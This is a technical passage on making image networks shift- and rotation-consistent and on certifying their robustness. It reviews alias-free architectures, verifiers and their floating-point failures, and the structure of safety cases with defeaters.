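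The factor (d + 1)/2 follows from the frequencies of the false waves. On a grid with u samples per pixel, a wave of frequency f can produce the same samples as one of frequency u − f. The polynomial's output reaches at most d/2 cycles per pixel, so every false wave has a frequency of at least u − d/2. The filter can remove them all if u − d/2 ≥ ½, or equivalently u ≥ (d + 1)/2. For example, squaring a wave of 3/8 cycles per pixel produces one of 3/4. On the original grid, this would become a false wave of 1/4, which no later filter could separate from a real one. With 1.5 samples per pixel, it stays at 3/4 and the filter removes it.

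Michaeli and colleagues applied this to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, using degree-two polynomials with learned coefficients. They also joined opposite edges of the picture, used an ideal low-pass filter before each later stride, and changed the normalisation to rescale a whole layer by one number instead of each pixel by its own. Consistency under half-pixel shifts rose from 92.0 to 100 percent, while accuracy fell from 82.1 to 81.0 percent. They think the new normalisation caused most of that drop. Training time rose from 84 to 418 hours, and the time to classify a picture rose from 1.4 to 9.2 milliseconds.

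Polyphase sampling gave the same network an exact guarantee for whole-pixel shifts, so it lost no accuracy when an attacker could choose any whole-pixel shift from a grid. The guarantee did not help when the attacker could choose from a set of fractional shifts. Accuracy was then 76.3 percent, slightly below the 77.8 percent of the unrepaired network.

The proof for AFC still requires cyclic shifts, but some real situations approximate them. Moving an object across a perfectly uniform background looks the same as cyclically shifting the whole picture, and some medical scans have nearly uniform backgrounds. Turning a panoramic camera on its axis produces a horizontal cyclic shift.

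### Worked comparison: a repaired vision transformer

*Alias-Free ViT* carries these methods over to a vision transformer, where attention needs a repair as well. Ordinary attention compares positions with each other and applies exponentials to the results, and this doesn't preserve fractional shifts. The redesign starts from XCiT, a transformer that compares channels instead. Let K, Q and V be the tables of keys, queries and values, with one row per position and one column per channel. An entry of KᵀV is

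Σₙ Kₙᵢ Vₙⱼ

summed over all positions n. A whole-position cyclic shift moves both factors together and leaves the sum unchanged. For fractional shifts, each wave in K and V turns by the same angle, and the angles cancel in the product. KᵀV is therefore invariant, and so is any function of it. Multiplying Q by the result mixes the channels in the same way at every position, so the output moves with the picture. The same argument covers KᵀQ, which XCiT uses to weight V.

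The redesign also cuts the picture into patches using a series of smaller strides, each with its own filter, instead of one large stride. A single filter strong enough for a stride of 16 would have removed most of the picture's fine detail.

The table compares the original network, a version with polyphase sampling, and the alias-free version on ImageNet, each in two sizes. All shifts in the table are cyclic. The last accuracy column counts a picture only if the network classifies it correctly under all 169 shifts on a half-pixel grid that reaches three pixels in each direction.

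| Network | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, whole-pixel (%) | Consistency, half-pixel (%) | Accuracy under every half-pixel shift (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, original | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 52.9 | – |
| Nano, polyphase | 68.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 62.9 | – |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.5 | – |
| Small, original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 71.3 | 69 |
| Small, polyphase | 81.3 | 100 | 94.0 | 78.2 | 98 |
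| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 | 487 |

(For the alias-free Nano model, an appendix gives a half-pixel consistency of 99.4 percent instead of 98.7.)

Polyphase sampling is the only repair in the table with a perfect score, but that score covers only whole-pixel shifts. Half-pixel shifts still changed the Nano model's answer one time in eight. The alias-free version is the better choice for a camera, but it made the Small model take seven times as long to train as the original. Most of the extra time is spent moving between grids, which the software does with Fourier transforms that current graphics processors handle inefficiently.

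The alias-free transformer lacks AFC's exact guarantee because it keeps GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Surrounding GELU with the finer grid and the filter removes much of the aliasing but not all, because GELU, like the ReLU, creates waves of unlimited frequency. Replacing GELU with polynomials in the Nano model raised consistency under half-pixel shifts from 98.4 to 99.6 percent but lowered accuracy from 70.4 to 65.8 percent. Keeping GELU only in the patch-cutting stage brought accuracy back to 68.5 percent, so most of the loss came from that stage, which may be too shallow to work well with polynomials.

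Losing 4.6 points of accuracy to gain 1.2 points of consistency is a bad tradeoff for most products, so keeping GELU was reasonable. But that decision changes what developers can claim in a safety case, because the 98.7 percent figure is a measurement of one trained model on one image dataset, whereas the polynomial version is backed by a theorem. Even with the polynomial version, 0.3 percent of whole-pixel shifts changed the answer. The paper attributes this to numerical error, and a rerun in FP64 could confirm or refute that explanation.

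The effect on accuracy also depends on how the model is trained. When the designers fine-tuned the Small models on three smaller image datasets, the alias-free version was slightly more accurate than the original on all three. When they trained from scratch on the same datasets, it was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate on each.

### Averaging over transformed inputs

Engineers who can't change a network's layers can run it on several transformed copies of the input and average the scores:

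F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), summed over all g in G

A finite set of transformations G is a group if combining any two of them gives another in G and each has an inverse in G. For example, the rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. If G is a finite group, F is exactly invariant for any network f, because replacing x with h·x, for any h in G, only reorders the terms in the average. For equivariance, the program applies the inverse transformation to each output before averaging.

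Averaging over transformations requires one run of the network for each transformation. Ercan's version averages over only four positions of the patch grid, so it takes four runs but is only a partial repair. In a network whose only defect is a total stride of 32, exact invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts would take 1,024 runs, as many as an exhaustive test.

Averaging over a small set of shifts gives a useful bound, even though the set is not a group. Suppose the program averages the class probabilities for n crops, each one pixel to the right of the last. If the camera moves by one pixel horizontally and the crops stay inside the frame, n − 1 crops reappear and only one is new, so no averaged probability can change by more than 1/n. With ten crops, the label cannot change if the top class leads by more than 0.2. This holds for realistic whole-pixel shifts and for any weights, but the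 bound grows with the size of the movement and, with ten crops, is no longer useful by ten pixels.

### Training on transformed data

Data augmentation is the simplest repair because it doesn't change the network's layers or running time. If the output should move with the image, the program has to transform the label too. The consistency a network learns this way can weaken on unfamiliar inputs.

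Chaman and Dokmanić tested this by turning the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, which none of their networks had seen in training.

| ResNet-18 version | Consistency, upright (%) | Consistency, upside down (%) | Accuracy, upside down (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shifted pictures | 97.8 | 84.9 | 45.0 |
| Widest blur | 98.2 | 89.2 | 46.2 |
| Polyphase sampling | 100 | 100 | 44.8 |

On familiar pictures, an auditor could easily take the three networks for near equals. On upside-down pictures, only the polyphase network, whose architecture guarantees it, still gave the same answer at every position. The guarantee did not improve accuracy, and the network's answer was wrong for more than half of those pictures.

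Michaeli and colleagues found the same pattern with blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ImageNet pictures. As the corruption got worse, the ordinary and polyphase networks lost a growing share of their accuracy to fractional shifts. AFC lost none to the shifts, although the corruption itself lowered its accuracy too.

### Building symmetry in or learning it from data

Such results favour building a symmetry into the design, but many engineers prefer to let a large general-purpose network learn it. The disagreement is mostly about accuracy. A built-in symmetry rules out functions that break it, which helps if the correct function has the symmetry and hurts if it doesn't. For example, a classifier that is exactly invariant to half turns can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

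*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence for building equivariance into a network. It compares interchangeable equivariant and non-equivariant versions of a single architecture, which is fairer than comparing unrelated designs. On point clouds (sets of points in space that describe a shape or a molecule), the more constrained versions did better when their symmetry matched the task, and giving the less constrained versions more capacity did not fully close the gap. But adding information that deliberately broke the symmetry, such as a fixed frame of reference, also improved results.

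*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) supports the case against strict symmetry. Its method removes from certain layers of a pretrained network the weight patterns that respond most strongly to a transformation. A cut-off b determines how much it removes. For a single linear invariant layer and one kind of transformation, such as rotation in a plane, the relative error is at most b·r + ε, where r reflects the range of the transformation and ε is the error of a first-order approximation. This result doesn't by itself bound the error of the whole network.

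On ImageNet, this raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 81.7 to 82.3 percent and cut its average invariance error for rotations of up to 30 degrees by more than half. DINOv2 gained one point of accuracy, and its error also fell by more than half. A stricter alternative, which uses a separate network to estimate each picture's orientation and then rotates the picture to a standard one, lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 points. In a test of predicting where pedestrians will walk, an exactly rotation-equivariant model had larger average errors than an ordinary one in four of five scenes, and the softened model had the smallest in all five. Exact symmetry may not have helped because walls and pavements give a real street preferred directions.

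The two results are compatible because a molecule's energy is the same in every orientation, whereas photographs have a usual way up. The amount of data also matters, as Shen and colleagues found with force models trained on few examples.

A safety argument has to consider which inputs it covers as well as accuracy. A team that can test on the kind of input the system will meet may do well with learned symmetry and a measured error rate. But the upside-down pictures are a reason not to rely on that error rate if the argument has to cover unfamiliar inputs.

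### Whether the repair protects against anything else

A repair protects against attacks that use the transformation it covers. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports a match. The evidence is mixed on whether a network whose answers stay stable under shifts also resists adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes that an attacker computes to alter the answer.

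Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, show how the harm can arise. Take two pictures with d pixels, all zero except for a single +1 in the first and a single −1 in the same place in the second. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it is free to look only at that place, an attacker has to change the pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. If the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears, the best it can do is weight all pixels equally, so it sees only their sum. The attacker can then subtract 1/d from every pixel of the first picture, which brings the sum to zero. The total size of this change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is

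√(d · (1/d)²) = 1/√d

For a 224 × 224 picture, this is 1/224, and no single pixel changes by more than 1/50,176, so a person would still see a white dot on grey.

Singla and colleagues prove that a simple shift-invariant convolutional network of infinite width has the same boundary, and trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Their cleanest experiment on real data used handwritten digits and a network with filters as large as the image. Changing only the amount of circular padding raised the network's consistency under shifts from 18 to 98 percent, and the more consistent versions were easier to attack. They also found ResNets easier to attack than AlexNet or vision transformers, which are less shift-invariant, but these architectures also differ in many other ways.

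Whether shift invariance makes a network easier to attack depends on the data. In an artificial task made of random patterns, the smallest successful attack averaged 0.033 for the shift-invariant network and 0.113 for a fully connected one. In another task made of regular waves, the shift-invariant network was harder to attack, at 0.272 against 0.129. A shifted wave is a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so invariance adds no new directions for the network to handle. Shifted copies of a random pattern point in many new directions, which leaves less room between the classes.

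Rotation can involve a similar trade-off. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can we have it all?* that robustness to spatial transformations conflicts with robustness to pixel changes in a simple statistical model. Singla and colleagues cite experiments by Kamath's group in which training on rotated pictures made both ordinary and group-equivariant networks more invariant to rotation but easier to attack.

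In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report the opposite. They added rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant branches beside the ordinary first layer of networks with 4 or 10 layers. Without any training on attacked images, the version with both branches withstood two standard attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than the plain network. A 10-layer network in which every convolution was equivariant was still 65 percent accurate under the stronger attack when the attack was limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.01.

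Several differences in the settings help to explain the disagreement:

- **Transformation.** Singla and colleagues studied shifts, while Wang and colleagues added rotation and scale to networks that already used convolution.
- **Source of the symmetry.** The digit networks became more invariant through their padding, and those in the rotation experiments through training. Most of Wang and colleagues' networks combined equivariant branches with ordinary ones, so they had no exact symmetry from end to end.
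- **Comparison.** The padding experiment changed one setting. An extra branch also gives a network different features to work with, so a gain in robustness needn't come from symmetry.

The gains also depended on how the network was built. When the rotation-equivariant layer was placed before the ordinary layers instead of beside them, the 10-layer network had almost no accuracy under the stronger attack at larger pixel changes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures with attacks of size 0.01, the plain network averaged 7.3 percent accuracy and the one with a rotation branch averaged 13.6 percent. The version with both branches, which was the best on clean pictures, averaged only 3.0 percent.

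The theory in Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't settle the matter either. They prove in their main theorem that an equivariant network is equally sensitive to pixel changes in a picture and in all its rotated copies, but that sensitivity can be high. The dot classifier meets the same condition for shifts, since its boundary is 1/√d away wherever the dot is.

The method of repair may matter too. Grabinski's project proposal, *Equivariant networks alias too!?*, cites earlier work on image networks as evidence that aliasing can make networks easier to attack, and it outlines a search for the same weakness in atomic models. A filter that removes aliasing could therefore improve resistance to attack while the added invariance reduces it, and the net effect would depend on the network and the data. Before claiming any protection beyond the repaired transformation, a team should train the old and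 new versions in the same way and attack both with the same methods and budgets.

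## Prove the property, and check the prover

A test at whole degrees of rotation leaves out every angle in between. A verifier covers such gaps by computing bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a stated set. If the bounds show that the right class scores highest throughout the set, the verifier issues a certificate that the label cannot change. Unlike an architectural guarantee, a certificate holds for only one set of weights, and usually only around one input, but it can cover networks whose strides and padding rule out an exact guarantee.

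A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one certifies every true property. Complete verification takes too long for larger networks, so most verifiers use bounds that are wider than necessary and leave some true properties unproved.

### Two ways to bound an output

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If one pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.5 and 0.6, then twice the first minus the second lies between −0.2 (0.4 − 0.6) and 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5). A ReLU narrows this to between 0 and 0.3. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives limits for the final scores.

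The other approach uses a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how much a function can magnify a change in its input. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the top one a margin of 2, and the Lipschitz constant of that margin is 4. Changing the input by ε changes the margin by at most 4ε, so no change smaller than 0.5, the certified distance, can alter the answer. With more classes, the top class's margin over each of the others needs its own check, because the runner-up doesn't always give the smallest distance. If a third class trails by 3 but its margin has a constant of 10, the certified distance falls to 0.3.

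*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives such constants for networks made of matrices and ReLUs. The operator norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart. The distance between two inputs therefore grows by at most the product of the hidden layers' norms. Multiplying that product by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final matrix gives the constant. With hidden norms of 2 and 1 and a row difference of length 2, the constant is 4. This is usually an overestimate, because a single change to the input is unlikely to be stretched as much as possible in every layer.

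These certificates measure a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which suits noise better than movement. If a white line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn black and 20 others turn white. With black as 0 and white as 1, the size of that change is √40, or about 6.3, far outside a certified distance of 0.5.

### Certificates for rotations and shifts

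The angle of a rotation determines all the pixels together, and a verifier can use this. Suppose one pixel has the value θ and another 1 − θ as θ goes from 0 to 1, and the label is safe as long as their sum stays above 0.5. The sum is always 1. Interval arithmetic lets each pixel vary independently from 0 to 1, so it bounds the sum only between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the label safe. Splitting the range of θ into four equal parts narrows the bounds to 0.75 and 1.25, which is enough to prove it. A verifier that tracks how each pixel depends on θ gets exactly 1 without splitting.

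Real pixel values don't follow straight lines as a picture turns. Super-DeepG, a tool that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present in *Certified geometric robustness*, therefore encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines. It finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Rotate the picture by a few sample angles, and find the line that lies below all the sampled values but as close to them as possible on average.
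2. Divide the range of angles into short pieces, and compute the gap between the pixel's value and the line at the middle of each piece.
3. Compute a limit L on how fast this gap can change. In a piece of width w, the gap can fall at most Lw/2 below its middle value, so lower the line far enough to cover the worst piece.

For example, if the smallest gap is 0.01, the gap changes by at most 2 per degree, and the pieces are 0.02 degrees wide, the gap could fall to 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Lowering the line by 0.01 makes it valid at every angle, including those between the samples. The upper line works the same way. Interval arithmetic is the special case in which both lines are horizontal. Super-DeepG then passes the lines to CROWN, an existing verifier, as if they were the network's first layer.

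The table shows results for rotations on the first 100 test pictures of three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). A picture counts as certified if the verifier proves that the network labels it correctly at every angle in the range. The MNIST network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The TinyImageNet network comes from a 2024 competition for verifiers and had no special training for rotation.

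| Pictures | Range of angles | Correct without rotation (%) | Certified (%) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98 | 98 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 1.90 |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 59 | 18 | 3.73 |

Super-DeepG's predecessor, DeepG, needed 211 seconds per picture for the MNIST digits and about 40 minutes per picture for CIFAR-10. The networks for both datasets contain strided layers and zero padding, so their design guarantees nothing about rotation, but the verifier still proved most individual pictures safe.

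The networks whose layers Cohen and colleagues describe have at most seven layers, far fewer than most commonly used image models. The share of pictures certified also drops quickly as the pictures become more complex. With only 100 pictures, the true share for TinyImageNet could plausibly be between about 12 and 27 percent. Uncertified pictures may still be stable, since the bounds may be too wide to prove it.

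Training a network to suit its verifier has not solved this. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a very fast interval-based verifier and uses it during training. On the paper's TinyImageNet network, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers, both this verifier and Super-DeepG certified about 13 percent of pictures for the same range of angles, but the network classified only 26 percent correctly even without rotation. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, which had no such training, the interval method certified at most 23 percent even when it split the range into ten million parts, while Super-DeepG certified 65 percent with twenty parts.

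Super-DeepG also handles scaling, shearing and shifts, but an auditor should check how it defines a shift. It computes each new pixel from neighbouring positions in the original picture and sets the pixel to zero where there are none. A certified shift therefore adds a black strip, whereas moving a camera brings in new scenery. This makes no difference for digits on a black background, the only pictures for which Cohen and colleagues report results on shifts. The tool covers only classifiers so far, although its developers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that locate runways.

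### Rounding errors that defeat a certificate

The proofs behind most verifiers apply to exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the network compute with rounded ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this mismatch in MIPVerify, a complete verifier whose bounds leave no room for error. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify only just certified it, then added tiny random changes to a picture at the edge of the certified set. In 82 of 320 cases, this produced a picture inside the set that the network labelled differently.

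The 320 cases came from 64 pictures and five ways of computing the same convolutions in the PyTorch library. The attack succeeded on 6 to 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on the method, so the same certificate can be true for one version of the software and false for another. CROWN, whose bounds are wider, did not certify any of the darkened digits. Jia and Rinard got it to certify a false property only on a network whose weights they had chosen.

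Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, did not need darkened pictures. They searched for a small change to an ordinary test image that altered its label, then tested whether a verifier would certify that the label stayed the same for all changes up to exactly that size. A sound verifier would never do so. One based on mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 cases for an ordinarily trained network. A verifier related to CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 for a specially trained network with a single hidden unit.

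These counts may be too high, because Jin and colleagues also rounded when they measured the distance, so some of the changes may lie just outside the certified set. When they repeated the attack on linear classifiers with a strict upper limit on the distance, the highest success rate for any digit classifier fell from 23 to 0.16 percent, though a correct certificate would allow no successes.

Jin and colleagues show that no fixed reduction of the computed distance is always enough to make it safe to certify, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. In one linear classifier they constructed, the error reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, which reduced the success rate of attacks against random linear classifiers to zero.

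### A Lipschitz constant of zero

Faults in a certifier's code can be much larger than rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues, who built a formally verified certifier, examined one that Leino and colleagues had published in 2021 and found a network for which it computed a Lipschitz constant of 0. The network has one input x and two scores, wx and −wx, where w is about 10⁻³⁸. Its answer flips when x changes sign, so a tiny change can flip the answer for an input near zero. The true constant for the margin is 2w, but squaring such a small number in FP32 gives zero, which probably explains the result. A constant of 0 implies that no change to the input can reduce the margin, so the program certified every answer at every distance.

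A related bug affected a more practical network, a digit classifier with 98.45 percent accuracy. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector at each step. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length, but it made the estimated constant far too low for a layer with very small weights. The program reported that 98.42 percent of test images were both correctly classified and certified at a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that distance that altered the label for 8,682 of the certified images. A third fault caused the program to certify any output in which all the scores were equal, even though the smallest change can alter the answer when scores are tied.

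The method was also unsuitable. Leino and colleagues estimated operator norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so if the program stops early, the constant is too small and the certified distance is too large.

### Sound in theory and sound in deployment

Fixing the certifier's own arithmetic doesn't guarantee that its limits hold for the deployed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits always contain the exact, real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for adding a list of known numbers.

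An example with arithmetic rounded to three significant digits shows why. The numbers are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 100 and −100, and their exact sum is 1. A verifier that adds them in that order gets 0.8, 1, 101 and finally 1. No step needs rounding, so its lower and upper limits are both 1. The deployed program starts with 100, so it loses each small number to rounding and returns 0 after subtracting 100. The verifier's limits are correct for the exact sum, but the program's answer lies outside them. If the label depends on whether the sum exceeds 0.5, the certificate is false.

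Following the program's order of operations would help the verifier, but exact arithmetic would not, because it would also give 1. If the verifier starts from 100 and rounds outwards at each step, the lower limit stays at 100 while the upper limit rises to 101, 102 and 103. Subtracting 100 leaves limits of 0 and 3, which contain both the exact sum and the program's answer.

The verifier's developers often don't know the order, which can change with the processor, the software library and the batch size. A verifier could try to find the order that gives the most extreme result, but sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is computationally intractable in general, as other researchers have proved for a closely related problem.

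To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the number format or the order of addition. One network classified 98.11 percent of digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time, and 0.11 percent when it handled one at a time. All eight verifiers missed the failures that depended on the number format, as well as the hardest case involving the order of addition. That case never caused a failure in the eight environments they tried, so it shows a gap in principle. An easier case did cause a failure in one environment, and four of the eight verifiers missed it.

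The networks were designed to deceive, and rounding rarely has such large effects in an ordinary network. The result matters most when a team gets a model from someone it doesn't fully trust, because the certificate is then supposed to replace trust.

Szász and colleagues explain what would make a practically sound verifier feasible, though they don't offer one. If the deployed program always adds numbers in the same known order, interval arithmetic is sound as long as it follows that order with the same precision and rounding. The batch-invariant kernels that keep users' requests independent could also help, because they remove one cause of changes in the order.

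Jia and Rinard suggest another solution, restricting the network's weights and intermediate values to coarse steps. Suppose these are all multiples of 0.1, so that every sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. If the accumulated rounding error is always below 0.005, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 gives the exact answer regardless of the order of addition.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

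Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. The proof covers the code as well as the method, and the program computes with exact fractions, so it cannot repeat the faults they found in the earlier certifier.

They replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the operator norm from above. It works because the norm of a matrix M is at most the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M. For example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 2. The first estimate is √(4 + 1), or about 2.236. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives 4 and 1 on the diagonal, so the second estimate is the square root of √(16 + 1), or about 2.031. Another round gives about 2.001. Stopping early is safe because it makes the certified distance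 smaller than necessary.

At a distance of 0.3, the program certified 95.74 percent of MNIST test images, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. The constants have to be computed only once per network, which took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. Checking an answer then takes about 8 milliseconds.

The proof still relies on several assumptions. Dafny accepts some facts about matrices as axioms, including the two behind Gram iteration. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases (the constants that most layers add to their sums), so it doesn't cover convolutional networks. Most importantly, its definition of a network uses real numbers, so the proof doesn't account for rounding errors when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

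### Accounting for the network's rounding

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026), one of the developers of the Dafny program, tested how much that last assumption matters. A Lipschitz bound is pessimistic, but its slack did not always absorb the rounding error. For three ordinary networks in FP32, Murray found pairs of images that disproved certificates, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search starting from certified test images found none at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3.

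The outcome changed when Murray altered the weights to increase rounding errors. The digit classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the Dafny program's method still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, 7.9 percent of the certificates were false. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss false certificates. So a real-arithmetic certificate may be good enough for an ordinary FP32 network from a trusted source, but the certifier cannot distinguish such a network from a manipulated one.

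No larger Lipschitz constant would solve this, because a rounded network has none. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds separate limits on the rounding error in the margin, E₀ at the input x itself and E₁ anywhere within the distance ε. For any nearby input x′,

computed margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E₁

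≥ exact margin at x − Lε − E₁

≥ computed margin at x − E₀ − Lε − E₁

If the last line is positive for every rival class, the rounded network's answer cannot change. With a margin of 2, a constant of 4 and rounding limits of 0.1 each, the certified distance shrinks from 0.5 to 1.8/4 = 0.45. The program also checks that no number becomes too large for its format.

The limits on rounding error hold for any order of addition, which answers part of the objection from Szász and colleagues. In the three-digit example, each addition can be off by at most 0.5 percent, and the absolute values of the five numbers add up to 201. After four additions, the result must be within 201 × (1.005⁴ − 1), or about 4.1, of the exact sum. The program's answer of 0 is within that range, but the range is wide for an exact sum of 1.

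The table shows the loss in verified robust accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier also certifies. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset. The last column uses extra measurements from running the same network in FP64, which show the actual size of the rounding errors.

| Data | Accuracy | Certified and correct, ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
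|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| HIGGS | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is small except for CIFAR-10. A network with the same hidden layers but trained on handwritten characters lost less than one point. Murray attributes the difference to the ratio of input size to certified distance, which is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the characters. Larger inputs allow larger rounding errors, and a small certified distance leaves little margin to absorb them.

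Precision matters even more. In FP64, allowing for rounding didn't reduce the number of inputs the program certified, but in the 16-bit format FP16 it certified none. The program rejects any network in which a layer's number of inputs, multiplied by the format's largest relative rounding error, reaches 1. For BF16, which many language models use, this rule would exclude any network with a layer of 256 or more inputs. Many processors add 16-bit products in FP32, which reduces the error, but Murray's theory doesn't yet model this.

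The two certifiers leave different gaps. Tobler and colleagues verified their program but assumed that the network computes without rounding. Murray accounted for rounding and checked the theory in Rocq, another proof checker, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its real-number calculations match the Dafny program's results exactly on three networks, which is good evidence but not a proof. The Python program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

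Super-DeepG addresses neither gap. Its derivation uses real numbers throughout. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the same family, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

### What every certificate assumes

Jia and Rinard recommend that sound verifiers state the requirements on the network's software for which their results hold. A full record covers six assumptions:

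- The weights are exactly those that the certifier read. Retraining the network or storing its weights in fewer bits makes the certificate invalid.
- The input set matches what happens in use, including the size of the change, the interpolation between pixels and whatever fills the edge of the picture. A high certified share on test pictures doesn't certify the next picture, which needs its own check.
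- The network runs at the assumed precision, both for stored numbers and for sums.
- The program adds numbers in the assumed order, or the proof covers every order. A new library version or batch size can change this.
- The hardware and its low-level software round as assumed. Some replace very small results with zero, as TensorFlow does in FP32, so Murray ran the networks with different software.
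- The certifier's own code is correct. An auditor can search the certified set for an input that changes the answer, using the deployed program. Finding one disproves the certificate, but finding none doesn't prove it.

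## Write the safety argument

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, based on evidence such as a theorem, a clean test or a certificate. The argument is needed because this evidence doesn't settle the question by itself, and writing it down lets other people check it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure with three parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the detector finds every person in the danger zone". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support.

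Reviewers challenge this structure with defeaters, which are often easiest to write as clauses beginning with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight. The defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

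Lee and colleagues distinguish five types of argument, which can overlap (demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative), and seven families of evidence. The family helps to show how a piece of evidence might fail. For example, a proof about a network's layers belongs to formal methods and stops applying when one of its conditions is false, while a measured consistency rate is empirical evidence and stops applying when the inputs in deployment differ from those in the test.

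An architectural guarantee can therefore be a premise in a safety case, as long as its conditions are stated with it. It can't be the conclusion, because a perfectly shift-equivariant network can still fail to detect people. A guarantee about one layer also doesn't automatically extend to the whole network. A team that writes "convolution is shift-equivariant, so our network is too" commits the fallacy of composition by assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Gohar and colleagues list this fallacy among the logical defeaters.

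Most guarantees also rest on idealisations, such as exact arithmetic or images that wrap around at the edges. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They ask safety teams to search for them and show that each is true enough for the decision being made. For example, a theorem about cyclic shifts does not strictly hold for any camera on a mast, because the camera's images don't wrap around. The team therefore has to show that the difference is too small to matter or cover it with other evidence.

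### What can happen to a defeater

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to AI systems. Under this method, a defeater removes the support for a claim until somebody resolves it, rather than just lowering a score.

If an investigation refutes the defeater, the claim is supported again. Whether anyone should then be more confident in it than before the doubt arose is an open question. If the investigation sustains the defeater, the claim becomes unsupported, or false if the defeater contradicts it outright. Every higher claim that depends on it also loses support, up to the top of the case. If the investigation reaches no result, even because the team ran out of time, the defeater remains and the claim is unsupported.

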